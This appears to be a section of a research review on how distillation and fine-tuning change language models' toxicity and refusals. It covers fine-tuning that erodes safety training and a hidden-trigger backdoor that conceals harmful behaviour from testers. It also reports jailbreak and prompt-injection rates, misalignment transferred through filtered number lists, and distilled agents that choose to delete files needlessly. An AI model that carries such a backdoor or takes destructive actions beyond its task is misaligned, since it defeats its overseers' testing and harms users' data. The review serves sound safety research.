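The audit also bears on whether harmful content or missing refusals does the damage. Chehbouni and colleagues read 4,200 of the roughly 42,000 preferred conversations in the harmless part. They judged 43.7% to be harmful, chosen only because the alternative was worse. In one, the user asks about paying an illegal immigrant off the books, and the chatbot recommends a website for buying slaves. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the chatbot had failed, for example by misunderstanding the question. Just 11.8% contained a proper refusal or an explanation of the harm. (When they labelled 400 conversations a second time, individual labels often differed, but the totals hardly changed.)

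If the sample is representative, about 18,000 of the preferred replies in the harmless part are harmful, or one in nine examples in the full dataset. All three student models became less toxic after training on data that included these replies, though they should have become more toxic if they simply copied harmful text.

DPO may explain part of this, since a model can learn to be less abusive from the contrast between two abusive replies, which the first stage, imitation, doesn't provide. Measuring toxicity between the two stages would show whether imitation alone had raised it. The audit also counts polite help with a crime as "harmful", which a toxicity classifier would not flag.

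The models often learned to give confused replies rather than to judge which requests to refuse. "Sorry" appeared in 20% of the outputs of GPT-2 trained on the full data, compared with 0.1% after helpful-only training. When asked how to terminate a contract, the Pythia model trained on the full data apologised and said it didn't understand the question. Because the researchers counted refusals by stock phrases, this reply counts as one. It also gets a low toxicity score, so a dataset can make a model less toxic by teaching it to give empty answers.

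### What students picked up from neutral questions

*LLM See, LLM Do* (Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues, 2024) varied the teacher. Llama 2 7B and Mixtral each answered the 52,000 Alpaca instructions, and the researchers trained three student models on each set of answers for one pass, without selecting answers for any property. They then gave the students 300 very toxic openings from RealToxicityPrompts, each with a Perspective score of at least 0.8. The table gives expected maximum toxicity, multiplied by 100.

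| Student | Before training | After Llama 2 7B's answers | After Mixtral's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 71.7 | 64.4 | 77.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 64.2 | 79.7 | 80.5 |
| Mixtral | 65.2 | 86.5 | 71.1 |

Five of the six students became more toxic, but they didn't become more like their teachers. Llama 2 7B's score rose by 5.5 points after it learned from Mixtral, although Mixtral was the less toxic of the two before training, so copying should have lowered the score. After learning from Llama 2 7B, Mixtral scored 86.5, well above what either model had scored before, and its toxicity probability reached 99.3%.

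Other properties also changed in unexpected ways. Llama 2 7B's answers averaged 197 tokens and Mixtral's 148, but each model averaged more than 330 after learning from the other. On a test of social bias, Llama 2 13B's score for disability rose from 7.7 to 13.9 after it learned from Llama 2 7B, which scored only 5.7. Mixtral became less biased overall after learning from the same teacher, although its toxicity rose sharply. When the researchers used the students as judges, the students did become more like their teachers. They agreed with the teacher more often about which of two answers was better, and came to prefer answers from its model family.

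Harmful text in the training data is an unlikely cause of the rise in toxicity, since the instructions were everyday ones. Shimabucoro and colleagues suggest that the student models lost some of their earlier safety training. But the researchers don't say whether they used the base or chat versions of Llama 2 and Mixtral, and the base versions had no safety training to lose. If they used base models, the students may have become more toxic because they had learned to respond at length to any prompt.

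A loss of general ability isn't enough to explain the rise in toxicity either. Mixtral's average on seven standard tests fell from 70.2 to 65.6 after it trained on Llama 2 7B's answers, but Llama 2 13B lost less than a point with the same teacher and still became much more toxic. Training the students on human answers to the same instructions would show whether it mattered that a language model wrote the original answers.

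### Choosing the least toxic answer

In a second experiment, Shimabucoro and colleagues selected the answers. They used 51,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts, about 11,000 of them toxic, and kept the test prompts out. For each opening x, they collected several candidate answers and kept

y* = the candidate y with the lowest toxicity(x, y),

as scored by Perspective. The student then trained on that answer in the ordinary way. In one version, Llama 2 7B wrote ten candidates for each opening. In the other, five models wrote the candidates: Llama 2 7B, Mixtral, Gemma 7B, Aya 8B and the much larger Command R+.

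Selection like this works best when toxic answers are uncommon. If each of five candidates independently has a 20% chance of being toxic, all five are toxic only 0.03% of the time. If each has a 90% chance, all five are toxic 59% of the time, and in those cases the student still learns a toxic answer.

For comparison, the researchers also trained students on a randomly chosen candidate. These are the expected maximum toxicity scores:

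| Student | Source of candidates | Before training | Random answer | Least toxic answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B | 71.7 | 68.1 | 50.7 |
| Mixtral | Llama 2 7B | 65.2 | 70.3 | 43.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | Five models | 71.7 | 70.5 | 42.7 |
| Mixtral | Five models | 65.2 | 72.6 | 42.5 |

Students trained on the least toxic answers scored 17 to 30 points lower than those trained on random ones. Each pair had the same student model, source of candidate answers and training method, so the choice of answers must have caused the gap. General ability changed little. Llama 2 7B's average on the standard tests stayed within half a point, and Mixtral's fell by 1.5 to 2.8 points.

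Training Llama 2 7B on the least toxic of its own answers lowered its toxicity by 21 points, without a safer teacher. Using a mixed group of teachers lowered it by more, but made almost no difference to Mixtral's toxicity.

The scoring is circular, as in the filtering experiments on C4, so the drop in toxicity may be exaggerated. An answer that expresses the same contempt in clean language may well be selected.

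### Fewer toxic answers or more refusals?

Choosing low-toxicity answers also changes how many refusals a student sees, because when one candidate refuses a toxic prompt and the other four continue it, the refusal will usually have the lowest score. The examples in *LLM See, LLM Do* suggest that the students learned more than how to refuse. Given an angry rant about politics, the original model continued the rant, and the retrained one declined to use insults. But given a threat to shoot children, the original continued with thoughts of suicide, while the retrained one wrote a milder continuation in which the speaker realised that he needed help.

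Training data that lacks examples of how to handle abuse may do more damage than data that contains some abuse. Mixtral scored 86.5 after training on Llama 2 7B's answers to the harmless Alpaca instructions, but 70.3 after training on random answers by the same teacher to the RealToxicityPrompts openings. The second dataset almost certainly contained more toxic text, yet it produced the less toxic student. The evidence is thin, though, because the second dataset also resembled the test more closely and the researchers generated its answers differently. With Llama 2 7B as the student, the result goes slightly the other way (64.4 against 68.1).

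The two causes could be separated by training four students on answers to the same prompts. The first would train on random answers, the second on random answers that aren't refusals, the third on the least toxic answers, and the fourth on the least toxic answers that aren't refusals. If the fourth student were only slightly more toxic than the third, removing toxic text would explain most of the improvement, but if it were much more toxic, the refusals would explain most of it. Comparing the first two students would also test the effect of uncensoring, which *Bring Your Own Data!* doesn't test. The experiment should also include harmful requests in polite language, because Shimabucoro and colleagues measured only toxicity.

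## Chatbot outputs used to fine-tune models that already had safety training

Shimabucoro and colleagues suspected that some of their student models had lost earlier safety training. Experiments on models known to have had such training show that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, whether a chatbot or a person wrote the data. The best-known recent case is the set of six open models that the Chinese company DeepSeek distilled from its R1 model. It is harder to interpret because only one of the six had safety training before distillation.

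### Training on Alpaca and Dolly

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, started from Llama 2 7B Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which both refused nearly all harmful requests. They trained each model for one pass on Alpaca or Dolly. They then gave it 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 5 for harm. The table gives the share of answers that received a 5:

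| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |

For Llama 2 trained on Alpaca, this is a rise from 1 instruction in 330 to 53. The model, test and system prompt were the same before and after, so the training must have caused it. Since people wrote Dolly, the effect doesn't require a commercial teacher. Alpaca did more damage than Dolly to both models, but it is also more than three times as large, so this doesn't show that chatbot text is worse than human text. (Alpaca had made LLaMA, which had no safety training, less toxic.)

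Qi and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may forget its safety training as new training changes its weights, or learning to be as helpful as possible may conflict with learning to refuse. Larger learning rates and smaller batches tend to change the weights more, and they generally did more damage, which fits the first explanation. Another experiment fits the second better, because it used only ten examples, which left little time for forgetting but directly encouraged compliance. The examples stressed obedience and contained nothing toxic, yet they raised the rate of harmful responses from zero to as much as 72% for Llama 2 and 87% for GPT-3.5.

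Explicitly harmful examples weakened the models' safety training far more than Alpaca or Dolly did. After training on 100 of them, Llama 2 gave the most harmful kind of answer 80% of the time and GPT-3.5 did so 92% of the time. Perspective, with a cut-off of 0.7, flagged only 17 of the 100 harmful answers in this training set, and Detoxify flagged 27. A developer who screened fine-tuning data with a toxicity classifier would therefore miss most of the examples that teach a model to comply with harmful requests.

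### How DeepSeek made its students

R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two rounds of reinforcement learning. The first mainly rewarded correct answers to problems in maths, code and logic. The second added rewards for helpfulness and safety. For safety, DeepSeek trained a classifier on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe, and used it to judge both R1's reasoning and its final answer.

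The students learned from about 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had collected before the second round. Of these, 600,000 were reasoning examples generated by a version of R1 that had been through only the first round, and DeepSeek kept only correct answers. The other 200,000 covered tasks such as writing, factual questions and translation, and came partly from the training data of DeepSeek-V3, an earlier chat model. Maths and code made up three quarters of the total. The breakdown by subject has no category for safety, so it is unclear how many refusals the students saw.

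Five of the six students started from base models:

| Student | Starting point | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Base |
| Qwen 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Base |
| Llama 8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Base |
| Qwen 14B | Qwen2.5-14B | Base |
| Qwen 32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Base |
| Llama 70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned, with safety training |

DeepSeek's model card lists the same starting points. Only the 70B student started from a model with safety training, so only it can show whether distillation eroded that training. Tests of the other five can show whether the distilled data taught them to refuse harmful requests at all.

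### The 70B student compared with its starting point

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, tested the 70B student alongside Llama 3.3, R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. GPT-4o judged most of the answers. These are the percentages of safe final answers, or of conversations without an attack in the case of phishing:

| Test | Llama 3.3 (starting point) | 70B student | R1 (teacher) | o3-mini |
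|---|---|---|---|---|
| AirBench: requests that break laws or company policies | 52.9 | 46.0 | 51.6 | 70.1 |
| Help with cyberattacks | 27.1 | 22.3 | 7.4 | 80.9 |
| Running harmful code | 70.4 | 43.2 | 49.6 | 95.4 |
| Phishing conversations | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 95.0 |

The student was less safe than Llama 3.3 on all four tests. The gaps on AirBench, which has 5,694 prompts, and on running harmful code are far too large to be due to chance. The 4.8-point gap on cyberattacks is only about 1.5 standard errors. Llama 3.3 already had almost no safety on phishing, so the student could not do much worse.

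On AirBench, the student also did worse than R1. If it had simply moved towards its teacher, it should have scored between R1 and Llama 3.3, so erosion is the better explanation. Zhou and colleagues also suggest this, citing Qi and colleagues. However, the version of R1 that wrote the reasoning examples had not yet been trained with the safety reward, and may have been less safe than the R1 that Zhou and colleagues tested. Even so, correct answers to maths and coding problems would contain little harmful text for a student to copy.

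Learning to reason at length before deciding whether to refuse could also have made the student model less safe. Training Llama 3.3 on short answers to the same problems would test this. If its safety fell by as much, the effect would not require long reasoning.

The student was 11 points safer than Llama 3.3 in AirBench's hate and toxicity category, but more than 20 points less safe on operational misuse and security risks. The harm from distillation was therefore mainly in compliance with dangerous requests. The hate category also measures whether a model complies with harmful prompts, and Zhou and colleagues didn't run a toxicity classifier on the answers, so their results don't show how often the student writes abuse in ordinary use.

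Distillation made the student harder to jailbreak than Llama 3.3 in Zhou and colleagues' test, although they write that it consistently reduced safety. Jailbreaks succeeded on 74.6% of attempts against the student, compared with 82.1% for Llama 3.3 and 73.9% for R1. Prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a text to override the model's real ones, succeeded on 39.0% of attempts against the student, compared with 25.1% for Llama 3.3 and 40.2% for R1. On both attacks, the student was within about a point of its teacher, R1. It may have learned R1's way of working through a prompt, which sometimes exposes a trick but can also lead the model to follow planted instructions.

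The student's unsafe answers may also be more useful to an attacker. When both models answered the same AirBench request unsafely, two automatic raters generally scored the student's answer as more helpful, though such raters may favour longer, better-organised answers like the student's. In the phishing conversations, the student averaged 1.96 out of 5 for persuasive skill, compared with 1.61 for Llama 3.3 and 2.89 for R1.

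Many other tests don't compare the distilled model with the model it was fine-tuned from. *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (Arrieta and Ugarte, 2025) reports that, on 1,260 test prompts, DeepSeek's model gave unsafe responses 12% of the time and o3-mini 1.2%. Despite the title, the DeepSeek model tested was the 70B version, which is Llama 3.3 fine-tuned on R1's outputs. Without a score for the original Llama 3.3, the paper can't show whether distillation caused the gap.

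### Visible reasoning

Users of R1 and its students can read the reasoning as well as the answer. Zhou and colleagues judged the two separately and found the reasoning less safe on every test where they compared them. These are again percentages judged safe:

| Test | Student's answer | Student's reasoning | R1's answer | R1's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AirBench | 46.0 | 40.4 | 51.6 | 48.5 |
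| Help with cyberattacks | 22.3 | 20.2 | 7.4 | 4.8 |
| Running harmful code | 43.2 | 35.0 | 49.6 | 38.9 |
| Jailbreaks | 28.7 | 15.3 | 33.2 | 18.9 |

(The jailbreak figures for final answers don't quite match the success rates given earlier in the same paper.)

In some cases, the model writes out how to do what the user asked, then refuses near the end because the act is illegal. The refusal is of little use because the user can already read the method. In milder cases, the model identifies the problem early and looks for a harmless way to help, while giving some general information.

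Llama 3.3 answers directly, so comparing it fairly with the student depends on whether the student's reasoning counts. An output as a whole is safe only if both its reasoning and its answer are safe. On AirBench, at most 40.4% of the student's outputs are safe by that standard, which puts it at least 12.5 points behind Llama 3.3, compared with 6.9 points when only answers are counted. The student plausibly did get its tendency to produce unsafe reasoning before a safe answer from its teacher, R1, since R1 has the same weakness and Llama 3.3 had no visible reasoning to begin with.

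### All six students on Chinese questions

The telecoms company China Unicom tested all six students in Chinese. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports how the models answered risky questions about discrimination and violations of social values from the CHiSafetyBench benchmark. Judging by the percentages, there were 463 questions. An answer can be neither a refusal nor harmful, so the two rates below don't add up to 100%.

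| Student | Refused: chat version | Refused: student | Harmful: chat version | Harmful: student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 59.0 | 59.0 | 15.8 | 7.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 64.1 | 60.5 | 7.1 | 3.0 |
| Llama 8B | 60.7 | 59.4 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 63.9 | 59.4 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Qwen 32B | 63.7 | 62.9 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Llama 70B | 52.5 | 55.1 | 6.9 | 3.5 |

Zhang and colleagues treat the chat versions as the models before distillation. According to DeepSeek's paper, that is correct only for the 70B student. The other five rows compare two ways of tuning the same base model, as with Orca 2 and Llama 2 Chat, so the study's conclusion that distillation damaged existing safety doesn't follow from them.

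In the only true before-and-after comparison, harmful answers fell from 32 to 16 out of 463, and refusals rose slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance. However, the 70B student's accuracy at identifying risky content in multiple-choice questions fell from 87.4% to 82.6%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the Llama models had seen little Chinese text, and that the distilled data, much of it Chinese, helped them understand and refuse risky questions. If so, the models' improved Chinese may hide some erosion of their safety training in this test.

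The smallest Qwen students gave fewer harmful answers than the maths-specialised chat versions. The 14B and 32B chat versions gave no harmful answers, and their distilled counterparts gave only six and four. Neither China Unicom nor Zhou and colleagues tested the five base models, so it is unclear from these studies how much of the students' behaviour came from pretraining. Base models seldom refuse, but these students refused about 60% of the questions, so their training data probably included some refusals.

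R1 itself refused about 67.6% of the questions and gave harmful answers to 0.7%, calculated from the averages the paper gives with and without R1. It refused more often than any of the students and gave harmful answers less often, although the 32B student's harmful-answer rate was close, at 0.9%. The students picked up only part of the finished R1's caution, which is unsurprising because their training data predated its safety reward.

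The results on discrimination don't suggest that the students became more hateful. All six refused fewer of these questions than the chat versions did, but most also gave fewer harmful answers. The 70B student's refusal rate fell from 25.9% to 19.8%, while its rate of harmful answers hardly changed, at 2.0% compared with 2.5% for the chat version.

### Refusals distilled from o1-mini

If harmless data erodes safety because it contains too few refusals, training on refusals should avoid the problem. Zhang, Liu and colleagues, a different team from the one at China Unicom, tried this in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026). They collected answers from the teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini, to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages, then used LoRA to train three open, instruction-tuned models on those answers. They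 tested the students on 3,150 other prompts in ten languages, including some languages absent from the training data, and used GPT-4o to judge the answers.

| Model | Jailbreak success before | After all o1-mini answers | After simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Gemma's rate rose by 16.6 points in the run shown here and by 14.7 points on average over several runs. The smaller rise for Qwen was also consistent across runs, but the one for Llama was not. In the researchers' tests, o1-mini's own rate was only 3.1%, so the students' rates moved away from their teacher's. The rise doesn't depend on LoRA, since training all of Gemma's weights gave a rate of 19.8%. Jailbreak success also rose in larger models, by 8.4 points for Llama 2 13B Chat and 6.8 points for Gemma 3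 12B, though by less than a point for Qwen3 14B.

Part of the rise in Qwen's unsafe answers may come from better language skills, because a model that can't write a usable answer to a harmful request looks safe on this measure. Before fine-tuning, 87% of Qwen's answers in Swahili were invalid, meaning irrelevant or unintelligible. Afterwards, fewer were invalid and more were unsafe.

Zhang and colleagues blame forgetting, the amplification of o1-mini's weaknesses, and what they call boundary refusals. In a boundary refusal, the teacher discusses a sensitive subject, such as a controversial historical event, without giving dangerous help. A student may learn to discuss such subjects without learning to withhold dangerous help. Using another model as a judge, the researchers classed 33% of o1-mini's answers as boundary refusals and 57% as simple refusals.

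When the researchers trained on the simple refusals alone, jailbreak success fell below its original level for Llama and Qwen and rose less for Gemma. The content of the answers therefore mattered a great deal, but the smaller dataset may also differ in other ways. The researchers used o1-mini's answers unfiltered, and if 3.1% were unsafe, as on the test prompts, the full dataset contained about 870 unsafe answers. Qi and colleagues seriously damaged models' safety training with 100. Keeping only simple refusals would also remove the unsafe answers, so boundary refusals may not be the main cause. Retraining without just the unsafe answers would test this, and training on an equally small random sample would test the effect of size.

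Even training on the simple refusals lowered accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems, from 70% to 61% for Llama and from 92% to 88% for Qwen, about as much as with the full data. This supports forgetting as one cause, because refusals contain nothing that should make a model worse at arithmetic. Training the student to match the teacher's full probabilities might not help either. Zhang and colleagues cite a manuscript reporting that this damages safety more than training on written answers does.

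### Distillation without permission

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying from its Claude models. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It wrote that illicitly distilled models "lack necessary safeguards" and are "unlikely to retain" the protections of the models they copy. It was particularly concerned that such models could help people develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

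Anthropic gives no safety measurement of any model distilled from Claude. It also competes with the laboratories it accuses and uses the same announcement to argue for export controls, so independent measurements would be valuable. Tests of the models distilled from R1 can't substitute for them, because DeepSeek was distilling its own model.

There is still good reason to expect weak safeguards in some of these models. Anthropic says the three laboratories sought out Claude's reasoning, coding and tool use. Data on those subjects would contain few refusals, so a model fine-tuned on it would learn little about refusing, and one that already had safety training might lose some of its tendency to refuse. The fine-tuned model would also lack any filters that Anthropic runs outside Claude.

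The same text has the same effect on a student model whether or not the developer had a right to use it. The student's behaviour depends on which answers the developer collects and what safety training follows. Anthropic also reports that DeepSeek had Claude write censorship-safe answers to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to steer away from those subjects. If that is right, a developer can distil the kinds of caution it wants and leave out the rest.

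The R1 results are also evidence against treating distilled models as a separate, unprotected class. The 70B student gave safe answers to 46% of AirBench's requests, compared with 53% for Llama 3.3, the Meta-tuned model it was trained from, and 70% for o3-mini. More than two thirds of the gap between the student and o3-mini on this test was therefore there before DeepSeek's training. Testing the claim about Claude would require training one copy of a safety-trained model on the kind of answers the laboratories collected and another on similar answers from a different source, then comparing both with the original.

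### Restoring safety after fine-tuning

Mixing safety examples into the new data helps, but it didn't fully restore GPT-3.5's safety in experiments by Qi and colleagues. After training on Alpaca, the model gave the most harmful kind of answer 31.8% of the time, up from 5.5% originally. Adding 250 safety examples lowered the rate to 21.8%, 500 lowered it to 19.7%, and 1,000 lowered it to 22.1%. When the model was instead trained on 100 harmful examples, adding 100 safety examples lowered the rate from 91.8% to 23.0%, compared with 1.8% originally. Qi and colleagues point out that the original model had been through RLHF, which a small set of written refusals may not match.

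China Unicom's repair of the R1 models worked better, at least on its own Chinese test. Zhang, Lei and colleagues trained R1 and all six students on about 50,000 examples that mixed safety answers with step-by-step reasoning. These are the averages for the six students:

| Measure | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Picked out risky content | 74.0% | 83.1% |
| Refused risky questions | 59.4% | 66.9% |
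| Gave harmful answers | 3.1% | 1.6% |

The repaired students also did better on average than the chat versions on all three measures. (For all seven models together, the text gives an 18.39-point rise in refusals, but the paper's table shows 8.39.) Maths scores fell by at most 3.1 points and coding scores by at most 4.1, while some science scores rose. The reasoning examples seem to have protected the models' abilities, but their contribution is uncertain because there was no version without them. The researchers also wrote the safety data to cover areas included in their benchmark, such as discrimination, and they report no results on jailbreaks or harmless requests.

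Reinforcement learning can also make a distilled model safer. *SafeWork-R1* (2025) reports that further training of the 70B student, including a stage aimed at safety, cut its rate of harmful answers on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, to 0.5%. The model did slightly worse on a graduate-level science test but better on competition maths. So a model can combine R1-style reasoning with a high rate of refusal.

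A model can score well after a repair and still be unsafe in some settings. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on a mixture of refusals and harmful examples in which the harmful behaviour depended on a hidden trigger. The model gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of ordinary test prompts, but to 63.3% when the trigger was present. Someone who releases a tuned model could use this method to hide harmful behaviour from testers who don't know the trigger.

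## Transfer through data that shows no harmful content

In the experiments by Qi and colleagues, harmless data weakened a model's refusals whether a chatbot or a person had written the data. In hidden transfer, by contrast, the student picks up one of the teacher's traits from text that shows no sign of that trait. Researchers have produced this effect many times since 2025, most reliably when the teacher and student started from the same weights. In nearly all of these experiments, someone had deliberately altered the teacher, so it is unclear how much the effect matters for open models trained on a commercial chatbot's answers.

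### Owls in lists of numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues described the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), which *Nature* published in 2026 under a different title. The basic experiment has five steps:

1. The researchers instruct a model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to love owls. This model is the teacher.
2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of numbers.
3. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
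4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about owls. This copy is the student.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a student model trained on lists of numbers from a teacher with a favourite animal or tree mentioned that favourite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a control student whose teacher had no favourite. The control student also learned from lists of numbers, so number training in general can't explain the gap. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers.

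Cloud and colleagues then used a misaligned teacher, which gave malicious answers to ordinary questions. They again kept only numbers, and removed those with bad associations, such as 666, 911 and 187 (the California penal code section on murder). About 10% of the student's answers were misaligned, compared with less than 1% for the control models. One of these answers supplied the headline of Hughes (2026), *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*. Students also became misaligned when they learned from the teacher's step-by-step reasoning, even after heavy filtering, although a filter is more likely to miss something in written reasoning than in numbers.

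In Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, the policy researcher Merve Hickok suspects that the filters missed meaningful references to the traits. Cloud replies that even the model that generated the numbers can't identify which ones came from a teacher with the trait. Better evidence against the objection is that traits mostly fail to transfer between unrelated models. If the numbers carried an ordinary meaning, as 666 does, a student with a different base model should have been able to learn from them too.

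### Why shared starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also have a mathematical argument for why the effect should occur between copies of one model. Let the teacher start from weights w and take one small training step d that strengthens the trait. On any input, this changes the teacher's outputs by about Jd, where J is a matrix that lists how much each output changes with each weight. The student also starts from w, so its outputs differ from the teacher's by this same amount. If the student now takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, that step is

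s = η Jᵀ(Jd),

where η is the step size. The overlap between the two steps is then

s · d = η |Jd|²,

which can't be negative. The teacher's step went directly downhill on the loss that measures the trait, so a student step that overlaps with it also lowers that loss. Nothing in the argument requires the inputs to have anything to do with the trait.

A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows how this works. Both weights start at 0. The model's score for choosing an owl is b, and its output on number questions is a + b. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises its b to 1, which also raises its number output to 1. The student trains only to match that number output. Since a and b affect the output equally, training raises them equally and stops when both reach 0.5. The student's owl score is now 0.5, although its training data contained only a number. In a different model whose owl score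 is a − b, the same training would leave that score at 0.

The argument proves only that a student with the same starting weights doesn't move away from the teacher's trait. It doesn't establish how far the student moves towards the trait, and the student doesn't move at all if Jd is zero on the training inputs. It also covers only a single small step towards the teacher's exact outputs, whereas real students take many steps on sampled text.

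In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), Blank, Bhatia and colleagues looked inside two open models and found that an instruction such as "love owls" acts much like adding a single direction to the teacher's activations. The student learns a similar direction from the numbers. A different model represents owls in a different direction, so training on the same numbers doesn't make it prefer them. The student also needed an adaptive optimiser, which rescales training updates. The push towards owls is small but consistent, and without rescaling, a few unusually large updates outweigh it. So even between copies of the same model, transfer depends on training details that the mathematical argument leaves out.

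### Small changes can make the effect vanish

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the animal experiments on open models and found that the effect appeared only in some models and training setups. LoRA trains a small set of added weights, and a setting called the rank determines how many there are. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, rank 8 means training about 66,000 weights instead of 16.8 million. With Qwen2.5 7B, a preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, and preferences for eagles, owls and wolves at rank 64. A preference for dolphins didn't transfer at any rank. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the model's weights, and they never found it in Llama 3.1.

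The system prompt mattered as much as the rank. These are the percentages of answers that mentioned wolves after rank-32 training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher model. The untuned model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers.

| System prompt in training | Tested as Qwen | Tested with no prompt | Tested as ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4 | 12.9 | 19.9 |
| None | 2.3 | 16.0 | 18.8 |
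| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.7 | 13.0 | 95.7 |

A student that mentioned wolves in almost every answer under one system prompt hardly ever did so under another. A developer who changes the system prompt could therefore remove much of the effect by accident, but could also miss a trait in safety testing if it appears only under the prompt used in training.

The paper's title overstates its evidence. Nief and colleagues tested the transfer of harmless preferences in fairly small models, not the transfer of misalignment. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the GPT-4.1 results depended on LoRA.

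### How much lost safety reached the student

In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) measured harmful compliance directly, rather than a harmless preference such as a fondness for wolves. They used Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. They shifted each teacher's activations at five strengths to suppress its tendency to refuse, then had it answer up to 1,000 harmless prompts. They trained fresh copies of the same model on these answers, and a control student on the unaltered teacher's answers to the same prompts.

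GPT-4.1 then judged how often each model complied with 100 harmful requests. The researchers define the transfer ratio as

(student − control student) / (altered teacher − original teacher),

so 0 means that none of the teacher's lost safety reached the student and 1 means that all of it did. The table leaves out the weakest setting, which hardly changed the teachers. Compliance rates are percentages.

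| Suppression of refusals | Llama 2 teacher | Llama 2 student | Ratio | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 1 | 2 | | 4 | 6 | |
| Mild | 14 | 1 | −0.08 | 23 | 12 | 0.32 |
| Moderate | 45 | 5 | 0.07 | 59 | 25 | 0.35 |
| Strong | 94 | 25 | 0.25 | 83 | 41 | 0.44 |
| Very strong | 97 | 33 | 0.32 | 92 | 60 | 0.61 |

The highest ratio is (60 − 6) / (92 − 4). The control students stayed close to their original compliance rates, so erosion from ordinary fine-tuning can't explain the rise to 60%.

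König and colleagues conclude that little transfers in Llama 2 until the teacher is badly compromised, while in Qwen2.5 transfer increases gradually. The claim about Llama 2 looks right, since a teacher that complied with 45% of requests produced a student that complied with 5%. The evidence for transfer from mild suppression in Qwen2.5 is weaker, because the rise from 6% to 12% is only about 1.5 standard errors.

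It is less certain that the transfer was hidden. König and colleagues discarded repetitive and broken answers but didn't screen the rest for content. A teacher that can't refuse may also give fewer warnings when answering harmless questions, and a student could learn this directly from the text. König and colleagues also didn't shift the teacher's activations in a random direction for comparison, which would show whether any disturbance of the teacher does similar damage. Training a different base model on the same answers would also help, because if its refusals weakened as much, the answers probably contained a visible signal.

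### Agents that learned to delete

An agent is a language model that acts through software tools, for example by moving files or suspending accounts. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B to prefer destructive actions, such as deleting a file. This copy, the teacher, then wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks, such as listing the contents of a folder. The researchers removed every plan that named a destructive tool or matched any of 25 word patterns, which included "remove", "clean" and "drop". They then trained a fresh copy of Llama on the remaining plans.

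The student was tested on 100 tasks where deletion was possible but unnecessary, such as dealing with a suspicious file. In one version of the test it only wrote a plan, while in the other it had working tools and could look around before acting. Of the two control teachers, one was trained on random harmless tasks and the other on the same tasks as the destructive teacher, but with reversible actions such as archiving a file. All figures are percentages.

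| Student | Destructive first choice, plan only | Destructive first choice, working tools | Something destroyed by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Llama 3.1 8B | 1.2 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| Random-task teacher | 16.4 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Reversible-action teacher | 6.9 | 4.9 | 11.2 |
| Destructive teacher | 35.5 | 24.9 | 33.9 |

The random-task teacher had no destructive habit, yet its student chose a destructive action in 16.4% of plans. Dang and colleagues explain that fine-tuning taught the students to write terse plans that commit at once to an action, sometimes a destructive one. When the agents could investigate first, both control students returned almost to the untrained rate. The destructive teacher's student stayed 20 percentage points above the reversible-action teacher's student, and this gap is the best estimate of what the destructive habit itself contributed.

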